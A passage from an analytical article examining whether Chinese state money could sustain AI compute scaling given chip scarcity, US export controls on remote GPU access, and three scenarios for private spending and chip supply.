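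Even seven campuses a year would not be enough for long, because servers wear out. If three-quarters of the 2 trillion yuan goes to equipment that lasts five years, replacing it will cost 300 billion yuan a year from then on, just to keep the same amount running. Scaling requires more each year, although cheaper and faster chips would reduce the bill.

### Chips are scarcer than money

The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.89 million for the United States. Feith cites these estimates in a paper for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

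A B300 has roughly two and a half times the rated speed of an H100, so Huawei's annual output would equal about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The Ulanqab campus holds the equivalent of about 123,000. By these estimates, Huawei's output would fill between one and three such campuses a year, while the draft plan would fund seven.

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and other Chinese designers also make AI chips, so the national shortfall is smaller than the estimates for Huawei alone suggest. Those estimates are uncertain. Huawei shipped around 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, but that count doesn't show how powerful the chips were. The state would also compete with private firms for domestic chips, because the draft plan would reserve 80 percent of its purchases for domestic suppliers.

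Foundry capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit chip output. The foundry SMIC makes the chips on a process roughly equal to the 7-nanometer generation. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC was already using more than 93 percent of its capacity. Every Chinese AI chip designer with government approval competes for SMIC's production lines. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and Huawei can't finish its AI processors without it.

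While chip factories are running at full capacity, public money mostly affects who gets the chips. If China Mobile buys 50,000 processors that Alibaba would have bought, the country's total compute stays the same. China Mobile's order would add compute only if it led manufacturers to build new production lines, which takes years. More money could also just raise prices. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment to stay expensive in 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028.

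Imports have covered much of the shortage so far. According to official figures, China added 600 to 800 EFLOPS of AI compute in the first half of 2026, equal to 600,000 to 800,000 H100s. That is more than the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce all year. Legal imports became easier in January, when the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

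That route was closing by November. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China.

### The American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent computers in other countries to use Nvidia chips without importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba trained large language models this way, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access to foreign data centers could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

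A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is intended to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

- A data center that provides "significant" computing to a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese parent, needs a license for its advanced American chips.
- Exporters need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters.
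- Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which could make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad.

The rule covers Brazil, which matters to ByteDance because its best-known data center project is there. The rule requires licenses, so its effect depends on how many BIS grants. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, which suggests that it will grant few for Chinese customers.

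Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent's next model would take longer to train. If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing, it expects to make a major release every twelve months or more instead of every six, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay it to early 2027 or later.

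Compute is only part of the reason for Zhipu's delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation had made good Chinese models cheaper to develop, and a developer that can no longer do it needs more compute of its own. State money can't restore access to the stronger models' answers.

The rule may also lower prices for everyone except Chinese companies. Data centers elsewhere in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and B300 rents fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November.

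Some Chinese executives are less worried about running models than about training them. Mitchell said Tencent could serve its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Lau said the efficiency of computing for training and inference was doubling every year. At that rate, the same chips would do eight times as much work after three years, so progress would continue even without more chips. But American companies also benefit from better methods and can use them on many more chips.

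Wu claims that T-Head's chips can already train very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, which gives Wu a reason to praise the chips, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips in 2025 is another reason for caution. Wu expects large-scale production in 2027 or 2028. Until then, Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026), and reduce its capital spending somewhat. It would make these cuts because of a chip shortage, while its cloud business is still growing.

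### Three situations

How far state money could support AI scaling depends on whether private firms keep spending and whether there are enough chips. The table gives a judgment for each combination that would cause trouble.

| What state money would try to keep going | Firms cut back, chips available | Firms keep spending, chips scarce | Firms cut back, chips scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Yes | Yes, mostly on domestic chips | Yes, though with little growth |
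| Domestic chip makers | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the main customer |
| One or two leading labs | Yes | Yes, by taking chips from others | Probably, but further behind American labs |
| Many leading labs | For a few years at most | No | No |

#### Firms cut back, but chips are available

State money could carry AI scaling around 2028 if chip production has grown as planned but Alibaba's and Tencent's cash flow has not recovered. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that domestic suppliers will meet about 76 percent of Chinese demand for AI chips by 2030, so supply on that scale is possible within a few years.

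If Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance halved their spending from the recent rate of 730 billion yuan a year, they would spend 365 billion less. The draft plan's 400 billion a year could in theory replace that spending, if all of it were new money.

Inference would be the easiest part to continue, because most of the machines would already exist and a carrier could rent them out for little more than their running costs. But the state would probably have to help data center landlords first. If ByteDance gave up a quarter of the space it rents, about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers would lose their tenant. Provinces would ask for help with those buildings, and money spent on them would not buy new chips.

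State money could also support one or two leading labs. DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan in its two funding rounds. If a lab needed that much every two years, two labs would cost 156 billion a year, or about 40 percent of the draft plan. Ten labs would cost 780 billion, nearly twice the plan. Beijing could afford that for some time, at about 0.6 percent of GDP a year, but it would have to choose the ten labs and keep funding them all, without market signals to help it decide which to drop. If each lab had a province or a ministry behind it, dropping any of them would be difficult, so every lab could expect to be rescued. Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint.

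The state would find it much harder to replace the private firms' customers. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users. A carrier could run the servers behind such an app, but ByteDance would still have to keep improving it. The most practical use of state money would therefore be to rent computing cheaply to the same private firms. Their models would keep growing at public expense, and the firms would keep any profit unless the state also took shares.

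#### Firms keep spending, but chips stay scarce

China was close to this situation in December 2026. Alibaba and Tencent were still investing heavily, and both said the new American rule would hold them back.

Extra money for data centers would do little here. Mitchell's remarks suggest that efficient models could continue to run inference on domestic chips. The most demanding agents and video models would be harder to serve, and developers were already rationing access in 2026.

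Public money would be more useful to the chip industry, where it could pay for memory plants, packaging lines and new foundry capacity. These investments can easily fail and might take three or four years to produce their first results, so they suit a patient state investor better than most private ones. They could matter a great deal by the end of the decade, because the Nvidia chips now in China will need replacing. Replacing a fifth of China's June 2026 stock in one year would take about 440,000 H100-equivalents, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Most of the stock is new, so the need won't be that large for a few years.

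The government could guarantee one lab enough chips, but only by taking them from others. A cluster the size of Ulanqab's would use between 31 and 79 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and two could use more than all of it. The state's useful power here is its authority to decide who gets chips, which costs it almost nothing to use. Companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot would get fewer chips, though they might have used them better.

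No amount of money could keep many labs at the frontier under these conditions. A state fund could buy more shares in Moonshot, but Moonshot would still have to wait twice as long between major models. Smaller labs could survive by improving existing models. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.4, which it released in November and built on a model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says the new design performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

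#### Firms cut back and chips stay scarce

A shortage of good chips could itself cause this situation. If Alibaba can't get enough compute to improve its models, customers may leave, and it will have less reason to spend.

The state could keep domestic chip makers in business fairly cheaply. Huawei expects about $12 billion of processor revenue in 2026, so buying all of those processors would take about a fifth of the draft plan's yearly budget. The orders would keep factories and engineers at work until designs improved, and the carriers could use many of the chips to run models for government offices, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

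If Alibaba and Tencent bought fewer chips, a well-funded national lab might get more because it would face less competition for them, although the country as a whole would do less training. The lab would still have far fewer chips than its American rivals, and fewer Chinese competitors to learn from.

The remaining labs would probably merge, specialize in small models or stop training new ones from scratch. State investors could keep some of them in business, but labs without enough compute add little to scaling.

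Officials would also be most likely to repeat the mistakes of 2023 with state money in this situation, because they would still have capacity targets to meet but few private customers to tell them which capacity was useful. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, has warned that the rush to add capacity could leave data centers idle, even though SMIC profits from the resulting orders.
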